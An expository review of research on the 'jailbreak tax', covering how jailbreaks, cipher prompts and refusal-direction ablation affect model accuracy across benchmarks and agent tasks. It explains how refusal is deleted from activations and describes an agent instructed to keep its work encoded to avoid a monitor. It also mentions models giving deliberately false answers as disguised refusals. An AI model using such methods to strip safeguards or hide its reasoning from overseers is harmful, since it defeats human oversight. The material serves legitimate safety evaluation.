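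The same control also bears on the unlocking view. The baseline was the LLaMA model as Meta released it, with its safety training in place. If a jailbreak could release ability that this training had suppressed, jailbroken accuracy should have risen above the baseline. The 70B model already solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems, which left little room for a rise. But it answered only 79.2% of the biology questions correctly, which left about 20 points for improvement, and overriding the ban only returned its accuracy to the usual level.

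This is good evidence that lifting a refusal does not make a model smarter, but the countermanding instruction targeted an artificial ban on one subject and may have left the effects of Meta's own safety training untouched. Someone who believes jailbreaks unlock ability could argue that those effects were still holding the model back. The GPT-4o experiment is harder to dismiss this way, because Souly and colleagues tested a model that had been through commercial safety training, using jailbreaks designed to defeat that training, and the most effective ones tended to lower its exam scores.

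### Fluent answers that may be wrong

School mathematics is a stand-in for the questions people jailbreak models to ask, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *JailMeter* that subjects with easy answer keys may not represent real malicious requests. Other researchers have therefore gone back to harmful questions and tried to grade the answers more carefully.

*JailMeter* introduces a grader of the same name, which removes everything in a reply that doesn't bear on the original question, then checks whether the rest is a complete answer. To test it, the researchers collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that contained no refusal and labelled each one by hand. A search for refusal phrases would have counted all 330 as successes, but only 73 (22%) gave a clear and complete answer.

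When the grader's makers used a smaller version of it to rescore 11 published jailbreaks, several did much worse than the original papers had reported. These were mostly methods that restate the request or break it into parts, and the request often drifted from what the attacker wanted to know. PAIR may have changed the mathematics problems in a similar way, so that the model cooperated but answered a slightly different question.

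Graders can disagree widely even about the same replies. In the *JailMeter* paper, the StrongREJECT method judged 80.9% of the 330 replies correctly, only three percentage points more than a grader would have scored by calling every reply a failure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on the same replies and found that StrongREJECT judged 93.0% correctly. JailMeter ranked below both StrongREJECT and another method, JADES, although the *JailMeter* paper had reported 97.3% for its own method. The two papers used different language models as judges, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Mu chose an uncensored Qwen model so that the grader would not refuse to read the material.

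None of this establishes whether the answers are true. JailMeter checks that a reply fits the question and is complete, and a made-up answer can pass both checks. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each reply with a reference answer, so that graders can tell an unhelpful or incorrect reply from a real success. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, by Mei, Liu and colleagues, argues that many of the jailbreaks that current methods identify may be hallucinations, content the model made up.

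*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Its method splits each reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one and checks that the steps come in a workable order.

| Dataset | Replies labelled successful | Still valid after checking | Share reclassified |
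|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |

The reclassified replies are those whose new labels differ from the old ones. The samples are small, and no independent expert decided which labels were right. Still, most of the differences involved false claims or faulty procedures rather than refusals, which suggests that many apparently successful answers would not have worked. The checking may also be too lenient, because Wu and colleagues found that an instruction as vague as "tighten until secure" could pass.

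Another test used 154 replies from models that had chosen to answer a harmful request with plausible falsehoods instead of refusing it. The StrongREJECT method counted 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks. The web-checking method did better but still accepted 42.2%. Nobody separately confirmed that each reply was false, so a perfect grader might not have rejected them all.

A model that gives a false answer on purpose, as in these replies, appears unable to answer when it is actually unwilling. A poor answer to a harmful question could therefore be a disguised refusal, and the model might be capable of a much better one. In principle, some of Claude's mistakes on EvilMath could also be disguised refusals, since its results on the harmless versions show only that it was able to solve the problems. This is a much less likely explanation for GPT-4o's lower scores on ordinary exam questions,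 which gave it no reason to refuse.

The model may also have had little knowledge to give. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, asked models directly, without jailbreaks, about drugs, weapons and financial fraud, using questions drawn from manuals and underground forums. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models, all now well behind the best. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and gave a model credit only if it was right every time. The models earned credit on 48% to 58% of the questions. On true-or-false questions they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

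The models chose the right option at least once in three tries on 82% to 84% of the questions, which Yan and colleagues interpret as considerable latent knowledge. I find that figure less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among four options would get 58%. The models were better at planning than at facts. On harmless tasks designed to mirror the structure of a crime, another language model scored their answers at about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness.

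If a model's knowledge of a forbidden subject is this patchy, a jailbreak has little to reveal, and a bad answer doesn't necessarily mean the jailbreak made the model perform worse. The model might have given the same bad answer without the jailbreak if it hadn't refused. Without that baseline answer to compare against, it is hard to tell whether a jailbreak made the answer to a harmful question worse.

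Yan and colleagues also tested how easily a menacing tone can fool a grader. They took 50 harmful answers and replaced all the true content with false content, but kept the tone. GPT-4o then graded the results under five published sets of instructions and, depending on the set, marked between 60% and 100% of them as successful jailbreaks. A user who finds a jailbroken model strikingly well informed could be making the same mistake, particularly if they can't check its answers.

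The most direct comparison is between a jailbroken answer and one from a helpful-only model, and Anthropic's researchers have done this on a small scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a contest in which people tried to get past the company's filters. Most of those who reported success had replaced dangerous terms with milder or vaguer ones. The answers they got often scored highly because they contained the key words the automatic grader checked for, but they lacked the detail needed to act on them. The paper shows two such answers that its reviewers judged less useful than a helpful-only model's. Two hand-picked examples are too few to show how often this happens, but in both, quality was lost on the kind of question people use jailbreaks to ask.

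## Do stronger models lose less when jailbroken?

Anthropic's stronger Claude models lose a much smaller share of their accuracy under jailbreak prompts than its weaker ones. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured an average relative loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. An earlier comparison of Llama models found no such improvement with size. Both results may be right, because the two studies tested models of different strength and used different kinds of jailbreak.

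### Five tests, with and without jailbreaks

Zhu and colleagues tested five Claude models: two versions of Opus (4.5 and 4.6), two of Sonnet (4 and 4.5), and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five. In its ordinary setting, Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results, so they also ran it at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason longer before answering. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products, whereas earlier studies relied mainly on attacks from academic papers.

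Besides GPQA Diamond and the biology part of WMDP, Zhu and colleagues used three narrower tests. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, CloningScenarios covers multi-step plans for copying and joining DNA, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical work with viruses. All the questions were multiple-choice and harmless. None called for a refusal, so the scores measure capability apart from willingness to answer.

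Someone who gets a poor answer from a jailbroken model can reword the question and try again, so Zhu and colleagues asked every question in ten ways. For example, they requested the answer outright or had the model criticise its first attempt. For each jailbreak and test, they reported the best of the ten scores, and they did the same for the baseline. Using only one way of asking would have made most jailbreaks look worse by several percentage points.

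### No average score above the baseline

The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The bottom row shows the relative loss, averaged over the five tests. The figures for the models in between are derived from the published scores.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
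| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP biology | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Virology test | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
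| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Average relative loss | 33.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The average jailbroken score is lower than the baseline in 29 of the 30 pairs and equal to it in the other, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort on ProtocolQA. If jailbreaks released suppressed ability, some of these scores should have gone up, since most of the baselines left plenty of room for a gain. Haiku 4.5, for example, normally gets fewer than half of the virology questions right, and with a jailbreak it averages less than a third.

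An average over 28 jailbreaks can hide gains from a few of them. On ProtocolQA, some jailbreaks must have scored above the baseline for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, unless all 28 matched it. But noise alone would put some scores above the baseline. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 108 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points at the baseline accuracy. To support the unlocking view, the same jailbreak would have to beat the baseline consistently across several tests.

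A jailbreak might also restore some ability while destroying more, which would hide the gain. Such a gain would be easiest to see in the mildest jailbreaks, which do little damage. The strongest model lost about 2% of its accuracy under one attack that leaves the question intact. If safety training had been holding back much of the model's ability in biology, and this attack had released it, the score should have risen.

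### How much the strongest model really loses

The 7.7% average loss depends heavily on one test. On CloningScenarios, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 24.5% of its accuracy, while its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also small. Its scores are consistent with 33 questions, which would make each question worth about 3 percentage points.

The relative loss on CloningScenarios grew from 17.3% to 24.5% at maximum effort because the normal score rose more than the jailbroken score. Maximum effort raised the normal score from 75.8% to 97.0%, or about seven more correct answers, and the average jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%.

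The accuracy a model keeps when jailbroken is a better guide to its potential for misuse than the share it loses. Jailbreaking Opus 4.6 lowered its accuracy, but at maximum effort it still outscored the weaker Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

The multiple-choice format of GPQA Diamond makes the trend more convincing. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If they fell to that level, Haiku 4.5 would lose about 61% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort would lose about 73%. Opus 4.6 could therefore have lost more, but it lost 5.5% while Haiku 4.5 lost 39.5%.

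Multiple choice may also make jailbroken models look better than they would on open questions. In half of the ten ways of asking, the answer options came in a second, plain-text message. A model that had only partly understood an encoded question could use the options to work out what the question was about. People who jailbreak a model to get instructions or an explanation have no answer options to give it, so the loss on their requests could be larger.

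### Why the loss shrinks

Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at reading altered questions. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how well a model decoded the questions and how well it did on the task. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The performance loss from jailbreaks without ciphers falls sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the next model up, and then stays in single digits. The loss from complex ciphers falls more gradually, and a few of these ciphers still noticeably reduce every model's performance.

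A model that understands the question perfectly may still perform worse if the jailbreak also requires it to disguise its reply, as some do. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly when they have to write their chain of thought in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

Models also tended to lose more accuracy under longer jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) each one added to a question, then compared that ranking with one by accuracy lost. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. It was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond but only 0.41 on CloningScenarios, where encoding the long questions makes nearly every prompt very long.

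The correlation with length also held among the 19 cipher jailbreaks (0.59) and among the other nine (0.72), so it doesn't appear only because ciphers tend to add a lot of text. To test whether strange-looking text did the harm, Zhu and colleagues also measured how badly a model predicts each piece of the prompt, and found no significant relationship with the loss. These results don't prove that length itself causes mistakes, because longer jailbreaks also tend to have more layers and more instructions to follow.

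There is weaker evidence that jailbroken models lose more accuracy on tests where reasoning helps more. Averaged over the six configurations, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP biology, where it hardly helps. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the five tests rank in nearly the same order by how much reasoning helps as by accuracy lost, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 the correlation is only 0.30, perhaps because that model often fails before it has understood the question.

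Because there are only five tests, swapping two can change the correlation a lot. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort gives 0.60. CloningScenarios also had a slightly larger average loss than GPQA Diamond, even though reasoning helps less on CloningScenarios. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and note that the tests also differ in subject and question length.

### The Llama models that did not improve

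Nikolić and colleagues had already concluded that the jailbreak tax is not smaller for more capable models. They compared LLaMA 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on biology questions and school mathematics. For most jailbreaks, the tax was similarly high at all three sizes. Only the countermanding instruction and many-shot jailbreaking, which both leave the question unchanged, consistently preserved the largest model's accuracy.

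The Llama models may all have been too weak to show the improvement. Both studies used biology questions from WMDP, on which the largest Llama model scored 82.8% without a jailbreak and Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2%, so by this measure the strongest model in one study was about level with the weakest in the other. Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on those questions when jailbroken, so both studies would lead us to expect a heavy loss at that level. The larger Llama models also differed little in accuracy, with the increase from 70 to 405 billion parameters adding only 3.6 percentage points on biology and 1.2 on mathematics.

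Models with equal WMDP scores can still differ in ability, though, because WMDP mostly tests recall. Haiku 4.5 could be much better than the largest Llama at following a convoluted prompt. The overlap makes it plausible that the jailbreak tax starts to fall only above a certain level of ability, but it can't establish where that level is.

The kind of jailbreak probably matters more. The attacks that most reduced the Llama models' performance used a second language model to rewrite the prompt, which can drop details that even the strongest model can't recover. Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that apply a fixed transformation, so a good enough model can still recover the original question.

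Zhu and colleagues searched for the best of ten ways of asking, which could have widened the gap between their strong and weak models. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer outright, while the Opus models made better use of longer instructions that split the work into steps. Nikolić and colleagues didn't run a comparable search, so they may have missed some of the ability that a larger model could still use. But a difference of several percentage points can't account for losses as large as 91%.

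The two studies also count different questions, which could affect how much the loss appears to shrink as models get stronger. Zhu and colleagues include replies too confused to contain a usable answer in the loss they report, while Nikolić and colleagues leave them out. If weak models give such replies more often than strong ones, Zhu and colleagues' method will show a steeper improvement with strength, even when both methods are applied to the same replies.

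Running the same jailbreaks, with the same scoring, on several model families could settle much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold for other developers' models, and they ask others to replicate it on those models and in other dangerous subjects such as chemistry. So far, the evidence for the trend comes from one company's models and mostly from biology.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that after safeguards are removed from the weights of Llama 3 models, the dangerous abilities that remain grow with model size. This is compatible with either finding about jailbreak prompts, because a larger model can lose the same share of its ability as a smaller one and still have more left.

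### Longer tasks for agents

An exam question takes one or two replies, but an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. An early mistake can ruin all the steps after it. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on an agent that does open-ended biology research and can hand parts of the work to copies of itself. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 so that refusals couldn't lower the scores.

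Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6% on 30 tasks. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, leaving about 35%. One jailbreak lowered its score by only 1.7%, while the worst lowered it by 75.6%. On the single-question tests, Opus 4.6 had an average relative loss of 7.7% or 11.4%, depending on the thinking effort.

At first the agent decoded its instructions once and then did the rest of the work in plain language. Zhu and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because a monitor reading the agent's steps would notice what it was doing. They therefore told it to keep its work encoded throughout, but only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher. The 40% loss therefore comes from an agent that only partly followed the instruction. The loss might be larger if the agent fully complied, or smaller if an attacker adapted the jailbreak more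 skilfully.

Thirty tasks is also a small sample, so the baseline score has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues attribute one of the large losses to attack text that displaced the agent's instructions. That is a fault in how they adapted the jailbreak and doesn't show that the model became less able. The test is reasonable evidence that long tasks are harder than exam questions to do under a jailbreak, but 40% is a rough figure.

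An earlier test, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), found very little loss. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in categories such as fraud and cybercrime, or 440 including variants. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight simulated tools. Each also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse. For example, the counterpart to buying a forged passport is reporting a lost one to a consulate. Most marking follows fixed rules, such as whether the agent emailed the right address.

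The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how easily a jailbreak can be mistaken for a gain in ability. With the main jailbreak, a single prompt template, the model's overall score on malicious tasks rose fivefold, from 13.5% to 68.7%. The score rose because the model became more willing to attempt the tasks, with its refusal rate falling from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the malicious tasks it attempted while jailbroken, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as the 82.0% it scored on the harmless counterparts without a jailbreak.

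Across all 15 models, the score on attempted malicious tasks under this jailbreak averaged 1.7 percentage points below the score on the harmless ones. Five models scored higher on the malicious tasks, and Claude 3 Opus had the largest gap, at 10.3 points. That gap may not mean the jailbreak unlocked any capability, because the model still refused 41.7% of the malicious tasks, and the ones it accepted may have been easier. Even without a jailbreak, it scored 72.2% on the few malicious tasks it attempted and 66.8% on the harmless ones.

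Models that rarely refused even without a jailbreak allow a fairer comparison, because they attempted nearly the same malicious tasks with and without one. Mistral Large 2 fell from 83.0% to 80.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 62.7% to 61.9%, and both losses are small enough to be noise.

Some of the small losses elsewhere may also be disguised refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, when told to write a post encouraging self-harm, would sometimes start the task but write a post discouraging it. Such a response is scored as a poor attempt at the task.

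AgentHarm doesn't show stronger models consistently losing less either. GPT-4o lost less than the smaller GPT-4o mini (5.7 points versus 10.1), but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash (6.5 versus 3.3). With losses this small, any trend would be hard to see.

The two agent tests differ in ways that could easily explain their results. The AgentHarm jailbreak left the request in plain language, and AgentHarm describes its tasks as relatively easy. The Claude agent had to do open-ended research, and under five of the nine jailbreaks it had to work in a cipher. A jailbreak that leaves the request readable seems to reduce an agent's performance only slightly on a short task, but nobody has yet shown how much performance a skilled attacker would lose on a long one.

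### When a degraded answer is still dangerous

Whether a loss of quality makes a jailbreak safe depends on what the attacker could do without the model. Anthropic takes this approach in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of its four criteria, "capability gain", measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, not whether it makes the model smarter. A jailbreak scores lower if only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out.

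In the company's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because no other tool could find the flaw. The same output would rate zero today because every security scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, a model that loses 8% of its accuracy could still be far more useful to an attacker than anything else available.

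Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. Their averages can't be used to estimate how much performance a successful attacker would lose, because most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers that now protect Anthropic's products. They recommend that developers assume a jailbroken model remains useful unless they have tested that model with that jailbreak on that kind of task.

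## Does removing refusal from the weights change benchmark scores?

Removing refusal from a model's weights usually changes its scores on ordinary tests very little. In two large sets of measurements, one from 2024 and one from 2026, the average change was a loss of about half a percentage point, and no edit reliably raised scores. Some edits did far more harm, including one that cut a model's accuracy in school mathematics by a quarter.

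### How deleting a direction works

A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations separately over harmful requests, which it normally refuses, and harmless ones, which it normally answers. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get the refusal direction, r.

To find how far an activation x extends along r, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. This sum is written r·x. Deleting the part of x that lies along r leaves

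x′ = x − r(r·x)

For example, let r be (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose a request that the model refuses produces the activation x = (5, 5, 2). Then r·x is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, so the part of x along r is 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0). Deleting that part leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2).

Now suppose a harmless request produces (1.4, 0.2, 2). Here r·x is 1, the part along r is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the deletion again leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The deletion doesn't affect anything at right angles to r, so the third number stays at 2. The two requests differed only along r, so the model can no longer distinguish them. In a real model they would still differ in many other ways, such as their subject, and the model needs those differences to write an answer.

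Real activations have thousands of numbers. If a model uses 4,096, deleting one direction leaves 4,095 independent directions. A direction chosen at random would account for only about 1/64 of an activation's length on average (the square root of 1/4,096), so removing it should rarely matter.

But the refusal direction isn't random, and the signals a model uses for other work may partly overlap with it. If a signal has an overlap of c with r, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way, deleting r leaves √(1 − c²) of the signal's length. An overlap of 0.1 leaves 99.5% of the signal, and an overlap of 0.5 leaves 87%. We can't work out from geometry alone how much a model's useful signals overlap with refusal, so researchers have to test the edited model.

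A cruder edit subtracts the same amount along r from every activation. In the example, the refused request starts at 7 along r and the harmless one at 1. Subtracting 6 moves the refused request to 1, where the harmless one started, but it also moves the harmless one to −5, far outside the model's usual range. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction stopped refusals about as well as deletion. But in all 13 models, it harmed the model's ability to predict the kind of text it normally writes more than deletion did. For Llama 3 8B, the prediction error rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after deletion and to 0.441 after subtraction.

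The direction also seems to predate safety training. In four base models, which had not had safety training, harmful requests already produced activations that pointed strongly along r. Safety training may therefore have linked refusal to an existing signal for something like harm or danger. If so, deleting the direction removes something the model learned in pretraining and leaves safety training's other effects in place, so it doesn't return the model to its state before safety training.

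### Thirteen models in 2024

Arditi and colleagues gave the same tests to each of their 13 chat models before and after the edit. The tests included MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Chat models rarely refuse questions like these, so willingness to answer should hardly affect the scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the edit for six of the models.

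| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 |

Most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 percentage points on GSM8K, or 13% of its original score. The standard error on that test is about 1.4 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be noise. Qwen 7B also lost 2 points on MMLU. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, but its mathematics score rose slightly.

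It is unclear why Qwen 7B's score fell. The three other Qwen models, which include smaller and larger ones, changed by no more than 1 point on GSM8K, so neither size nor model family is an obvious explanation.

Few of the individual changes mean much, but about 70% of the 39 scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K fell, and the average change was a loss of about half a point. If the edit had no effect, we would expect about as many rises as falls. Scores from the same model aren't independent, so these results don't prove that the edit causes a small general loss, but they fit poorly with a general gain.

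The researchers ran these tests without the formatting that marks a conversation, following a public leaderboard's practice at the time. This treats both versions of a model alike, but it might miss damage that appears only when the model is used as a chatbot. The averages also leave out TruthfulQA, on which every edited model did worse.

### Deleting a random direction instead

A benchmark score could fall after an edit because the model lost refusal or just because the edit disturbed its weights. To tell which, researchers can delete a random direction from another copy of the same model and compare the scores.

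Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* as a check on a different experiment. They were studying whether a model notices that an attacker wrote the opening words of its reply, and whether refusal plays a part in noticing. They gave 1,000 MMLU questions to six models and their edited copies. The table shows each model's original accuracy and the change in percentage points after each kind of deletion.

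| Model | Original accuracy | Refusal direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Deleting the refusal direction changed the scores by an average of −0.1 points, and deleting a random direction changed them by an average of +0.1. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the small gains in four of the models are not evidence that the deletion released any ability. Qwen3 32B changed the most, losing 2.1 points. Deleting a random direction did not change that model's score, so deleting the refusal direction in particular may slightly reduce performance, but one such result among six could easily be chance.

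The control also helps to rule out the possibility that removing refusal made the models more capable but the edit did enough damage to cancel the gain. Deleting a random direction should cause the same general damage to the weights without releasing anything that refusal was holding back. It barely lowered MMLU scores, so general damage could have hidden only a small gain. Damage specific to the refusal direction could have hidden a larger one, but it would have had to cancel the gain almost exactly in model after model.

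This was a narrow test, because the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't show their working. The edit also affected refusal very unevenly. Gemma 3 12B's answer rate on harmful requests rose by only 10.6 percentage points, so its steady MMLU score is weak evidence about what happens when refusal disappears completely.

A model's behavior can change even when its MMLU score barely does. Qwen3 14B normally said it had intended a reply far more often when it had written the whole reply than when an attacker had written the opening. Deleting random directions eliminated that difference, though the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. Removing one direction among thousands can evidently have a larger effect than its small share of the space suggests.

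### When an edit damages arithmetic

The editing method can affect a model's benchmark scores more than the removal of refusal itself. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* tested three editing methods on the same three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One method automatically searches many versions of the edit for one that leaves few refusals and changes the model's output little. The other two make a single edit. The table shows each model's original accuracy on GSM8K and the change in percentage points under each method.

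| Model | Original accuracy | Automated search | Single edit, method A | Single edit, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

The automated search reduced Yi's accuracy from 70.9% to 52.1%, a relative loss of 26.5%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the drop is too large to be noise. The largest gain, 1.51 points for the same model under a different method, could be noise.

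Mathematics scores fell by far the most. No method changed any model's score by more than 1.6 points on MMLU or on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

A small loss of accuracy on each step can cause a large drop in the score on multi-step problems. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It solves about 94% of such problems (0.99⁶). If an edit lowers its accuracy on each step to 96%, it solves only about 78%. The score falls by 16 points, compared with 3 on a test with one step per question.

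The paper also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some of the same mechanisms. Two other methods barely changed Yi's math scores, which counts against this explanation. But the main results give the number of remaining refusals only for the automated search. If the single edits removed less refusal, they may have preserved the scores partly because they changed the model less. A fair comparison would use edits that leave the same number of refusals.

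The study also ran each edit only once and tested compressed versions of the models to save memory. Those choices probably don't explain an 18.8-point fall, but they make the smaller differences between methods less certain.

### Forty-two edited copies in 2026

The largest and most recent set of results comes from Young, who made 42 edited copies of ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Unlike the 2024 study, this one tested the models in their normal chat format. It used GSM8K and four other benchmarks:

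- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, for example about the length or format of a reply.
- HumanEval and MBPP ask for short computer programs and run them to see if they work.

The table shows the changes across the 42 copies, in percentage points. The averages are derived from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
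|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | −0.6 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | 500 | −0.2 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | −0.2 | −3.7 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.3 | −6.7 | +4.9 |
| MBPP | 500 | −1.3 | −13.2 | +1.6 |

A single score had a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points, depending on the model and the test, so Young treats differences of 1 or 2 points as noise. Averaging each copy's five score changes gives a steadier figure. These averages ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and ten of the 42 copies lost more than 1 point.

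This time the worst drops were in programming, not mathematics, and average losses on GSM8K, a math benchmark, were tiny. The math losses may be small partly because several of these models solve more than 90% of GSM8K problems, so the test is easy for them. Writing a long program may now be a better test of whether small errors add up.

The size of the loss again depended on the kind of edit. One method isn't limited to a few directions and can change the weights much more broadly. Copies made with it lost 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.3 for all the others, and one of them had the largest average loss of any copy.

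Young also used a version of the norm-preserving edit that Jim Lai had suggested might unlock reasoning. The average score across the ten models fell by about 0.3 points, with scores rising for three models and falling for seven. Lai's gain on a leaderboard measure of reasoning came from one model, and nothing in Young's results indicates that it is typical.

Olmo 3.1 32B came closest to a consistent gain, improving slightly on average under all four methods used on it. Nearly all of the improvement came from HumanEval, where the copies gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points. All four comparisons use the same original score, so if the original model failed a few of the 164 problems by chance, every copy would appear to have improved. The copies did no better than the original on MBPP, which also tests programming, so chance is a more plausible explanation than released ability.

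An edited version of Qwen2.5 7B had the largest average gain, but it still refused 52.6% of harmful requests, down from 72.1% before the edit. If refusal had been suppressing ability, we would expect the largest gains in models that had lost most of their refusal behavior.

Incomplete removal also complicates the evidence that editing barely lowers scores. The 42 copies still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals, and an edit that leaves many refusals in place might be expected to lower scores only slightly. But Young also tested eight edited models published by other people. Four of them refused less than any of Young's own copies of the same model, and their average scores stayed within 1 point of the original's. One of the four refused only 0.7% of harmful requests. At least some models can therefore lose almost all of their refusals without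 a noticeable drop in scores on these tests.

### Why a small change in output can hide a large loss

People who edit models need a quick way to check for damage. A common one is to compare the probabilities that the original and edited versions give to the first word of a reply to a harmless request. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the original model's probability for each possible word, q is the edited model's, and Σ means adding the results for all the words. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero. Suppose the original model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Here" 10% of the time, while the edited model begins with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Here" 20%. Then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

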